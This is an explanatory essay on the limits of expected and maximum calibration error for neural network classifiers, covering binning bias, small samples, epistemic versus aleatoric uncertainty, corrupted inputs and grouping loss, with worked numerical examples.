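# What expected and maximum calibration error miss about epistemic uncertainty and noisy inputs

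## Confidence, calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

Expected calibration error (ECE) and maximum calibration error (MCE) are the two usual measures of how closely a classifier's probabilities match how often its answers are right. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as tissue samples into cancerous and healthy. Most classifiers are now neural networks, which attach a probability to every answer, and people often act on that probability as well as the answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnostic network that should pass a patient to a human doctor whenever its confidence is low, which works only if the network is wrong more often when its confidence is low.

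A network computes its probabilities in two steps. It first produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network that classifies animal photographs gives a picture the scores 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for toad. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it chooses, so here the network answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.66. With K classes, confidence cannot fall below 1/K, so a two-class network has a confidence of at least 0.5 even on an input that resembles nothing in its training data.

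Softmax makes a network's outputs add up to one, but it does not guarantee that predictions with a confidence of 0.66 are correct 66% of the time. Guo and colleagues compared a small 5-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest that once a large network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence, though they do not claim to have shown that this is the cause.

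A model is calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes with probability p, a fraction p come true. Guo and colleagues apply this to a classifier's confidence, so every value p from 0 to 1 must satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{chosen class is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. The idea is older than neural networks: Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, trace it to early work on weather forecasting.

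Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, not of any single prediction. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and it rains, nobody can tell from that day alone whether 70% was the right number. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) notes that the same is true of neural networks, because calibration is defined using accuracy, which only a collection of predictions has.

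The definition also covers only the top probability. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, describes two networks that predict "no creature" for the same road image with equal confidence, but divide the remaining probability differently between "person" and "animal". A self-driving car might need to treat the two outputs differently. Stronger definitions include class-wise calibration, which requires each class's probability to match that class's frequency, and multi-class calibration, which requires the whole list of probabilities to match the frequencies of all the classes together. ECE and MCE, as usually computed for neural networks, test only the weakest definition.

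### The two measures

Confidence is a continuous quantity, so hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value, and nobody can count how often a model is right at precisely 0.8. The usual way round this is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into M intervals, or bins, and to treat the predictions in each bin as if they had made the same claim. For bin $B_m$, let $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ be the fraction of its predictions that are right and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. With n predictions in all,

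$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$$\mathrm{MCE} = \max_{m}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, and MCE is the largest gap in any bin. Both are zero for a perfectly calibrated model, apart from sampling noise.

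Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced expected and maximum calibration error in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014), although the usual citation is their later paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015). They wanted to show that a classifier's probabilities can be corrected after training, and they used the two measures to score the corrections. Their version differs a little from the current one. It dealt with yes-or-no outcomes, used ten bins, and compared the predicted probability of "yes" with the frequency of "yes", so it included predictions near 0 as well as those near 1.

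In one of their simulations, a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, was accurate but poorly calibrated. It classified 99% of the test cases correctly but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.14 and a maximum calibration error (MCE) of 0.35. Their correction method lowered the ECE to 0.00 and the MCE to 0.03 without changing the accuracy.

Guo and colleagues applied the measures to neural networks with many classes, replacing the probability of "yes" with the confidence in the chosen class. They used ECE as their main measure and recommended MCE for high-risk uses, where the worst gap may matter more than the average one. They assumed that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution.

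ECE remains widely used, including by some researchers who recognize its flaws. In lecture notes for a university course, Valdenegro-Toro describes it as the measure that scientific publications commonly report and recommends it as the default for comparing models. Chatterjee and Barber, who propose a replacement, also regard it as the most widely used measure of miscalibration. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) acknowledges that a model with uniformly high confidence can get a deceptively low ECE when most of its answers are right, but still reports ECE because readers can interpret it and earlier work used it.

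MCE is less common, but it appears in medical work such as *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, which reports it alongside ECE for a screening score meant for use at new hospitals. *Socrates Loss* (2026) omits MCE because a bin with very few predictions can dominate it.

Confidence can be measured in several ways in a large language model. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares confidence taken from the model's logits, from a number the model states in its answer, from how hesitant the wording is, and from repeated sampling of the same question. It scores all of them with ECE, among other measures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) objects that ECE requires one number per prediction over a fixed set of classes, which free text does not supply. The same paper accepts that existing measures apply directly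 once someone can mark each answer right or wrong and attach a confidence number to it, so the objection loses much of its force in those cases.

### A worked example

Take a classifier that makes 1,000 predictions, which fall into three bins.

| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 558 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.0120 |
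| 0.75 | 350 | 245 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.0175 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.042. The MCE is 0.25, from the bottom row.

An ECE of 0.042 means that confidence differs from accuracy by about four percentage points on average. But in the bottom row the model is right only 15 times out of 50, where its confidence implied 27 or 28. If those 50 cases were the patients with an unusual form of a disease, the model would be failing specifically those patients, but this would barely affect ECE because they make up a twentieth of the total. Correcting that bin completely would lower ECE only from 0.042 to 0.0295.

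MCE picks out the bad bin but doesn't reflect its size. It would be 0.25 whether the bin held 50 predictions or 500. Changes in the other bins don't affect it either, as long as their gaps stay smaller. If accuracy in the top row fell from 0.93 to 0.71, the model would be badly overconfident on most of its predictions and ECE would rise to 0.174, but MCE would still be 0.25.

Neither ECE nor MCE shows whether a model is overconfident or too cautious. Both use absolute gaps, so an accuracy of 0.80 in the middle row, which would make the model too cautious there, gives the same values as an accuracy of 0.70. They also miss variation within a bin. The 350 predictions in the middle row could be a mixture of near-certainties and near-coin-flips that averages out to 0.70. Such a spread of true probabilities behind one prediction is called grouping loss. Both values also depend on where the evaluator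 draws the bin edges and how many predictions fall between them.

A classifier can also get a perfect calibration score without becoming any more useful. The classifier above is right 818 times in 1,000. Suppose it kept all its answers but reported a confidence of 0.818 for every one. All the predictions would fall into one bin with no gap, so ECE and MCE would both be zero, but a doctor could no longer use the confidence to pick out the doubtful cases. In a smaller example from Pavlovic, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 has an ECE of 0. Valdenegro-Toro lists such models as degenerate cases and concludes that calibration cannot be the only goal of training.

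### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A confidence of 0.5 can have very different causes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate this by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put 0.5 on each answer in both cases. Nobody can do better than 0.5 for the coin, but anyone can look up "kichwa" in a dictionary and learn that it means head.

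The doubt about the coin is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even if we know the true probability for the input. The doubt about the word is epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the true probability itself. More data or a better model could reduce it. For a classifier, the true probability is $p(y \mid x)$, the chance of class y given the input x. *JUCAL* (2026) draws the same distinction. If we knew $p(y \mid x)$ exactly, we would have no epistemic uncertainty about x, even if the probability were spread over several classes.

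The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how the input is described. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that an observer with a full account of the coin's physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so some of the aleatoric uncertainty becomes epistemic. Similarly, Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once a second is added. A "true probability" is therefore always conditional on a particular set of inputs.

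The term "reducible" also needs care. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric and yet remains however much training data of the usual sort is added. An example is the result of a coin toss that happened before data collection, which determines the test label but leaves no trace in the training data. Looking at the coin would reveal the result, but more training examples would not. So "more data" in the definition has to include data of a different kind.

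The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters in practice when a decision can be postponed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report an argument common among Bayesian statisticians that someone who has to decide now should act on the overall probability, wherever the doubt comes from. They answer that many decisions can wait. A doctor can order another test or ask a colleague, and an engineer can collect more training examples of the cases that a network handles badly. These steps help when the uncertainty is epistemic but do little good when it is aleatoric.

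An ordinary classifier gives one list of probabilities per input, which cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow an example from weather forecasting, in which one forecaster is very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, while another offers 20% as a best guess from very little data. A second-order predictor can represent the second forecaster's doubt about the 20% because it outputs a distribution over probabilities. That distribution might show that the chance of rain is probably near 20%, but that anything from 5% to 50% is plausible.

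The simplest way to build a second-order predictor is an ensemble, several models trained for the same task, whose disagreement is read as epistemic uncertainty. Take an ensemble of two networks that have to say whether a scan shows a tumour. On the first scan both give a probability of 0.5. On the second, one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. The average is 0.5 both times. Valdenegro-Toro gives the standard formula for separating the two situations, which uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that for two classes runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (an even chance):

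$$\underbrace{H\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\, p(y \mid x, \theta)\,\bigr]}_{\text{total}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\bigl[\,p(y \mid x, \theta)\,\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;=\; \text{epistemic}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the individual networks and $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ for the average over them. The total is the entropy of the average prediction, which is 1 bit for both scans. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the separate predictions. For the first scan this is also 1 bit, so the epistemic part is zero. For the second it is 0.47 bits, so the epistemic part is the remaining 0.53 bits. ECE computed from the average prediction uses a confidence of 0.5 for both scans.

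Disagreement between networks is only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake and agree on a wrong answer. Researchers also don't all accept disagreement as the definition. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, each certain of its answer. If the two answers are opposite, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when measured by disagreement. It is close to zero when measured by how many models remain plausible, because the learner has ruled out nearly all of them. The definition used here, uncertainty about the true probability, does not determine which measure to use.

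### Corrupted inputs

The other gap in ECE and MCE is that test sets mostly contain clean inputs, whereas in use, cameras get dirty or lose focus and people mistype. A corruption is a change to the input such as blur, sensor noise or typing errors. Researchers usually apply corruptions at graded severities to see how a model's performance changes as the input gets worse.

The standard collection for images comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset, and applied 15 types of corruption to them, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy JPEG compression. Each type has five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions in all. They define a classifier's corruption robustness as

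$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\bigl[\,\mathbb{P}(f(c(x)) = y)\,\bigr]$$

or in words, its accuracy averaged over the corruptions c that it is likely to meet. That makes it an average-case measure. Adversarial robustness, by contrast, concerns the worst small change that an attacker could design for one particular classifier.

The same severity level can be harder for one type of corruption than for another. Fog often hides an object more thoroughly than a change in brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each classifier's error on a corruption by the error of AlexNet, an older network, on the same corruption. *SwordBench* (2026), which still uses the collection, leaves out severity 5, the top level, because the object is often no longer visible. Whether the object is still visible helps separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If fog completely hides the dog in a picture, no better model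 could find it, and the added uncertainty is aleatoric. If a person can still see the dog but the network cannot, at least part of the problem lies in what the network has learned.

A network's accuracy on clean images does not show how well it handles corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that error on clean images fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50, a much deeper network, but the extra error caused by corruption hardly changed in relative terms. This result for accuracy may not hold for calibration, because a model that makes more mistakes on blurred images could remain calibrated if its confidence fell by the right amount.

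Critics of ECE and MCE must support two claims. The first is that a calibration score does not reveal epistemic uncertainty. Someone who guesses at a long list of two-choice Swahili questions, always with confidence 0.5, will be about as well calibrated as someone who calls coin tosses with the same confidence. The second is that a score on clean data does not reveal how a model behaves under noise. Two models could have the same clean score even if, as noise obscures the picture, one model's confidence falls along with its accuracy and the other's stays at 0.95.

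## Errors that come from binning, and how far they can be repaired

ECE has an exact definition that involves no bins. Write Z for the probability a model states and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it does not. The exact value is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z] - Z\,\bigr|\,\bigr]$$

or the average distance between a stated probability and the frequency with which predictions at that probability come true. The binned formula only estimates this quantity. Some objections to ECE concern the estimate, and more data or a better estimator can answer them. Others would stand even if someone knew the exact value.

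*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies two sources of error in the binned estimate. Each bin's averages contain sampling noise, and overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bin cancel out. Narrower bins reduce this cancellation but increase the noise, so no number of bins removes both errors.

### The number of bins

The classifier in the worked example made 1,000 predictions and had an ECE of 0.042 with three bins. Merging the bins into one gives an average confidence of 0.86 and an accuracy of 0.818, so the ECE is still 0.042, because the model is overconfident in all three bins. If accuracy in the middle bin were 0.80 instead of 0.70, the ECE would still be 0.042 with three bins but only 0.007 with one, because underconfidence in the middle bin would offset most of the overconfidence in the other two.

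*V-ECE* (2026) generalizes this by treating binning as one way to fit a curve of accuracy against confidence. If the curve is fitted on separate data, it only has to show correctly whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each point for the estimated average absolute gap between accuracy and confidence to be correct on average. Where the curve is on the wrong side of the stated confidence, the error is proportional to the true gap there.

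This cancellation is different from grouping loss, though the two are easy to confuse. Predictions that cancel inside a bin have different confidences, so narrower bins can separate them, but no choice of bins can remove grouping loss.

The number of bins can also change which method of correcting a network's confidence looks best. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) scored several such methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using between 10 and 50 bins. The ranking of the methods changed with the number of bins, and changed much more when the bins had equal width than when they held equal numbers of predictions. The customary range of 10 to 20 bins does have some support. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) reports that researchers who chose the number by cross-validation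 on a task with 5,000 data points got 14.

Language models that state their confidence as a number raise a different problem, because they reuse a few values and so leave most bins sparse or empty. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers. LLaMA-4-Maverick gave exactly 90 in 35.6% of cases. With ten equal bins, 0.90 falls on an edge, so convention decides whether these answers share a bin with answers at 85 or at 95. Evaluators hardly need bins for such models, though, because they can group answers by the exact number stated. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in only 79% of those. Binning does not cause this gap of 0.21 between confidence and accuracy.

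### Small samples and nearly empty bins

A perfectly calibrated model will rarely be right on exactly 75% of its predictions at 0.75, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 50 heads. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, chance deviations in either direction add to it. For n predictions with probability p, the average gap from chance alone is roughly

$$0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A perfectly calibrated model with the same three bins as our classifier would therefore have an average ECE of about 0.014. With 100 predictions in the same proportions, its average ECE would be about 0.043, slightly more than the miscalibrated classifier's score on 1,000 predictions. Lane points out that this affects comparisons, because the same model tends to get a lower ECE on a larger test set.

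Nobody knows the true calibration error of a real network, so the bias is hard to measure directly. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulation instead. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, treated the curves as the truth, and drew artificial test sets from them. The usual estimate was most biased for perfectly calibrated models, so it is least reliable for the models researchers are trying to build. In a further simulation, they needed more than 10,000 examples to detect a calibration error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 they could detect only errors above 10%. They averaged squared gaps, so the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary ECE. Chatterjee and Barber prove, also for squared gaps, that the bias becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number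 of predictions.

Chance affects MCE far more than ECE, because MCE ignores how many predictions a bin holds. Suppose a bin contains a single prediction with confidence 0.55. Its gap is 0.45 if the prediction is right and 0.55 if it is wrong, so MCE will be at least 0.45 however good the model is. Modern networks routinely produce such bins because most of their confidences are close to 1. Lane notes that in a histogram published by Guo and colleagues, the two lowest bins are empty and the other low bins are nearly empty.

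A large MCE can still reflect real miscalibration. In the worked example, the MCE was 0.25 and came from a bin of 50 predictions. The standard deviation of that bin's accuracy due to chance is about 0.07, so a gap of 0.25 is very unlikely to be noise. With only 5 predictions in the bin, the standard deviation would have been 0.22, and chance could easily have produced the same gap. An MCE is therefore almost impossible to interpret without the size of the bin it came from.

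### Only the top class

Nixon and colleagues added errors to the labels to test how much ECE misses by scoring only the top probability. As the errors increased, the networks became less confident, their second and third predictions were correct more often, and ECE became a worse measure of calibration across all the predicted probabilities.

ECE also pools all the classes, so overconfidence in one can offset underconfidence in another. Nixon and colleagues corrected an ImageNet network by histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data. ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but a version that computes the gaps between confidence and accuracy separately for each class fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. Histogram binning adjusts almost exactly what ECE measures, so the 0.015 overstates how well it calibrated the network. The 0.181 is probably too high, though,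 because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class and chance gaps must account for part of that figure.

Top-class ECE ignores the probabilities assigned to the other classes, and more data will not fix this. Class-wise versions include them by binning the probabilities of each class separately. With many classes, however, most of the probabilities are tiny and dominate the average, so Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out those below a threshold such as 0.01. Binning predictions by all their class probabilities at once is impractical, according to Lane, because nearly all the bins would be empty.

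### An infinitesimal change that moves ECE by almost a half

Even the exact ECE, with no bins and unlimited data, can behave strangely. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example with two equally common inputs, a and b. The outcome is always 0 for a and always 1 for b.

A model that predicts 0.5 for two equally common inputs, a and b, is perfectly calibrated if the outcome is always 0 for a and always 1 for b, since half of the outcomes are 1. If the predictions change to 0.499 for a and 0.501 for b, the model is no longer calibrated. The outcome is 1 in none of the cases where it predicts 0.499 and in all of the cases where it predicts 0.501, so both predictions are off by 0.499 and ECE rises from 0 to 0.499. Even smaller shifts away from 0.5 would bring ECE closer to 0.5.

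| Prediction for a | Prediction for b | Exact ECE | ECE with 10 bins | ECE with 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0 |

An even number of bins puts an edge at 0.5, which separates the two predictions, while an odd number puts both in the middle bin, where their errors cancel. This difference arises in the original form of ECE, which bins the probability of "yes". It disappears if we instead bin confidence in the chosen class. The second model correctly answers "0" for a and "1" for b, both with confidence 0.501, so the two predictions share a bin and ECE is 0.499 whatever the number of bins.

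Whether the jump is a defect depends on what a calibration score is for. Gopalan and Hu regard the second model as very nearly calibrated, because a negligible adjustment would make it perfectly calibrated, and they want a measure that reflects this. But anyone can tell the outcome by checking which side of 0.5 the second model's prediction falls on, and a stated probability of 0.501 badly understates how predictable that outcome is.

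### Better bins and corrections for chance

The simplest repair is to choose the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. Roelofs and colleagues found that these adaptive bins gave less bias than equal-width bins on all three image datasets they simulated. Adaptive bins also prevent a single prediction from determining MCE, but they become wide where predictions are rare. If we sort our classifier's 1,000 predictions into ten bins of 100, the 50 worst share a bin with 50 from the middle group. That bin has an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.50, so MCE falls from 0.25 to 0.15 and understates the miscalibration of the worst 50.

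Debiased estimators keep the bins but subtract an estimate of how much of each gap is due to chance. The result can be slightly negative, which is unusual for an error but harmless. Roelofs and colleagues propose the monotonic sweep, which starts with two equal-sized bins and increases the number until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next. They assume that a reasonable model's accuracy does not fall as its confidence rises, so a dip is probably noise from bins that have become too small.

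The sweep had the lowest bias for realistic networks, but the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated ones, so the best choice depends partly on how well calibrated the network is, which is what the estimator is meant to measure. Both are better than common practice. When Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to pick a correction method for each of ten networks, the standard version agreed with their best estimate of the correct choice for three networks and the sweep for seven. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the sweep for all its calibration measurements.

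### Smoothing and the distance from calibration

Better bins reduce bias but don't remove the jump in the two-input example, which is a property of exact ECE. For that, the definition has to change. Gopalan and Hu start from the fact that ECE is the largest value of

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,w(Z)\,(Y - Z)\,\bigr]$$

over all functions w with values between −1 and 1. The best w is +1 wherever the model is too cautious and −1 wherever it is overconfident, which turns every gap positive. In the example, w has to leap from −1 to +1 between 0.499 and 0.501. Smooth calibration error forbids such leaps by requiring that w change no faster than its argument. The two values of w can then differ by at most 0.002, and the error comes to about 0.0005.

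A second approach asks how far the model is from the nearest perfectly calibrated one:

$$\mathrm{dCE}(p) = \min_{q\ \text{calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|p(x) - q(x)|$$

This is the distance from calibration. In the example it is 0.001, because moving both predictions back to 0.5 calibrates the model. The measure is intuitive and changes smoothly, but Gopalan and Hu use another construction to show that it can't be determined exactly from predictions and outcomes. Suppose a model predicts 0.375 half the time and 0.625 the other half, and the outcome is 1 in half of the cases for each prediction. If there are only two kinds of input, each with a true probability of 0.5, the nearest calibrated model always predicts 0.5 and the distance is 0.125.

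But the same predictions and outcomes could come from four kinds of input:

| Share of inputs | True probability | Prediction | Nearby calibrated prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

Changing a fifth of the predictions by 0.125 each is enough here, so the distance is at most 0.025. Smooth calibration error cannot distinguish the two cases either. It does give the smallest distance compatible with the data, to within a factor of two.

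### Guaranteed upper bounds

None of these repairs guarantees that a model's exact ECE is below a given figure. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) gives such guarantees for binary classifiers. Some assumption is unavoidable, because earlier work proved that even if the true frequency varies continuously with the stated probability, in some cases every estimator stays wrong by a fixed amount, however much data it receives.

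Their first bound assumes a limit on how much the true frequency rises and falls in total as the stated probability goes from 0 to 1. If the frequency only rises, the total is at most 1. Their second bound needs no assumption about the original model, because they add a little random noise to each output, which makes the relation between probability and frequency smooth. On film reviews, spam and CIFAR images, noise with a scale of 1/64 barely lowered AUROC, which measures how well scores separate the two classes.

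The guarantees require a lot of data. Even with the second method, Ciosek and colleagues needed about ten million labelled examples to bring the bound within one or two hundredths of the true value, and in theory halving that margin takes eight times as many. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000. The researchers also tested ordinary binned ECE on four artificial problems where they knew the true calibration error. It was highly competitive on three, but on the fourth its error stayed large even with more data. An evaluator with a real dataset cannot be sure which kind of problem it resembles.

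### How often the jump matters for real networks

In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) defend ECE and work out exactly where it jumps. ECE changes smoothly around a model only if it equals the average distance between the model's predictions and the true probabilities. Almost every real network strictly fails this condition, because the inputs given a prediction of 0.8 will include some whose true probability is higher and others whose true probability is lower. But a small change produces the jump only if it moves the predictions for the first group one way and those for the second group the other, and accidental changes are unlikely to separate the groups so neatly.

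To test whether the problem arises in practice, they built a version of ECE whose value cannot jump. Logit-smoothed ECE adds random noise to the model's raw score, converts the result back to a probability and then measures the calibration error. On the two-input example, binned ECE swung between about 0 and 0.5 as they varied the number of bins from 1 to 100, while the smoothed version stayed near zero for all but the largest amounts of noise. They then compared the two measures on three networks for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on a range of ImageNet models. Binned ECE barely changed with the number of bins, and the smoothed version stayed close to it. On each CIFAR dataset, the same network had the lowest error under both measures.

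This is good evidence that the jump seldom distorts ECE for ordinary image classifiers, though Chidambaram and colleagues say their evaluation is not comprehensive. The test sets had 10,000 images or more, so the results provide little evidence about small samples. The agreement probably arose because nearly all the gaps were in the same direction, as in our worked example. The bin counts included 1, and ECE can be the same with one bin as with many only in that case. Recalibrated networks tend to have small gaps in both directions, so the choice of bins matters more for them.

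### What the exact value would still leave out

Even with all of these problems solved, a model's exact ECE would depend only on pairs of predicted probability and outcome. Gopalan and Hu observe that most calibration measures likewise ignore the inputs themselves. In their example, exact ECE is 0.125 whether there are two kinds of input or four. But with two kinds, the true probability is 0.5 for every input, while with four, a tenth of the inputs are certain to have outcome 1 and get a prediction of 0.375.

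The exact value would also apply only to the mix of inputs in the sample. If a hospital used the classifier from the worked example on patients for whom the worst group made up 50% of predictions and the other two groups 30% and 20%, ECE would rise from 0.042 to 0.141, even if accuracy within each group stayed the same. If the scans were also blurred, accuracy within the groups could change too, and even a precise estimate from the original sample would not show by how much.

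## Why a calibration score cannot show how much a model knows

Even an exact calibration score, free of any error from binning or small samples, would not show a model's epistemic uncertainty. The argument has three premises:

1. A calibration score groups inputs by the probability the model gives them, and compares that probability with how often the predictions in the group come true.
2. Inputs in the same group can have different true probabilities.
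3. The frequency in a group reflects the average of its true probabilities, so it can match the model's prediction even if none of the individual probabilities does.

If these hold, a model can have a calibration error of zero and still be wrong about the probability for every single input.

The first premise restates the definition of ECE, and the third is arithmetic. The second holds because a network reduces an image of thousands of numbers to a single confidence, so many possible images share each value, and nothing ensures that they are equally hard to classify. This is true even though a network rarely gives two test images exactly the same confidence. How much the true probabilities within a group differ in practice remains an open question.

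*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) calls a model calibrated if its inputs can be sorted into groups so that the model's prediction for each input is the average true probability in that input's group. A single group may hold every input, so a model that always predicts the overall average counts as calibrated.

### Fair coins and biased coins

Johnson and colleagues point out that a model might predict a 50% chance of heads because it has learned that a coin is fair, or because it does not distinguish between coins with opposite biases. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for every coin. In world A, all the coins are fair. In world B, half land heads with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.9.

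| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of heads | 0.5 for every coin | 0.1 for half, 0.9 for half |
| Overall frequency of heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ECE and MCE | 0 | 0 |
| Model's average squared error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lowest possible average squared error | 0.25 | 0.09 |

In world A, the prediction is exactly right for every coin, and nobody could improve on it. In world B, it is off by 0.4 for every coin, and someone who could tell the two kinds of coin apart would call 90% of tosses correctly instead of 50%.

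Any other score that uses only the model's outputs and one toss of each coin also fails to separate the two worlds. The model predicts 0.5 for every coin in both worlds. A coin picked at random in world B lands heads with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, just as in world A. For n coins picked independently, every sequence of heads and tails therefore has probability $1/2^n$ in both worlds, so any such score has the same distribution in both. It would not help to test a million coins, or to replace ECE with a debiased or smoothed version, accuracy, AUROC or the Brier score (the average squared error in the table).

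To tell the two worlds apart, evaluators need a different kind of information, such as the results of tossing the same coin twice. The two tosses match 50% of the time in world A and 82% of the time in world B. Johnson and colleagues build on this by training models to predict pairs of labels. Looking at the coins may also help if the two kinds differ visibly.

Language models that write free text raise the same problem. Johnson and colleagues give the example of asking a model to describe digit 5641 of π. The model may give a low probability to the reply "That is 7" because it has not learned the digit or because many other replies would be acceptable, such as one that calls the digit odd, and the probability alone does not show which reason applies.

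### Grouping loss

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, take the term "grouping loss", for the spread of true probabilities behind one prediction, from a 2015 paper by Meelis Kull and Peter Flach. For a yes-or-no outcome and squared errors, it is

$$\mathrm{GL} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q - C)^2\bigr]$$

where Q is the true probability for an input and C is the average true probability among all inputs with the same prediction. ECE compares the model's prediction with C, so it leaves out the distance from C to Q. Grouping loss is 0 in world A and 0.4² = 0.16 in world B. In world B this accounts for the whole difference between the model's squared error of 0.25 and the lowest possible value of 0.09.

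We can determine little more about an ordinary classifier's grouping loss from its outputs and labels than we can for the coins. The classifier in our worked example has accuracies of 0.93, 0.70 and 0.30 in groups of 600, 350 and 50 predictions. With the same confidence for every prediction in a group, its grouping loss would be 0 if the true probabilities within each group were all equal, and 0.123 if every prediction was either certain to be right or certain to be wrong.

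High accuracy does not rule out grouping loss either. Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a calibrated classifier that predicts only 0.2 or 0.7. Half the inputs that receive 0.7 could have a true probability of 0.55 and the other half 0.85, while those that receive 0.2 could be split equally between 0.05 and 0.35. Each true probability is on the same side of 0.5 as its prediction, so no classifier could be more accurate, yet every prediction is off by 0.15.

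Whether this matters depends on the decision. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also imagine a group of patients to whom a calibrated model gives a cancer risk of 0.6. Half of them could be certain to have cancer while the other half have a risk of only 0.2. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk above 0.5 would treat half the group by mistake. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) works out when grouping loss must lead to such mistakes. With an average risk of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, the true risks can have a variance of up to 0.04 without any of them falling below the threshold. The variance in the cancer example is 0.16, so some patients' true risks must be below the threshold. If the average is exactly at the threshold, any variation will cause mistakes.

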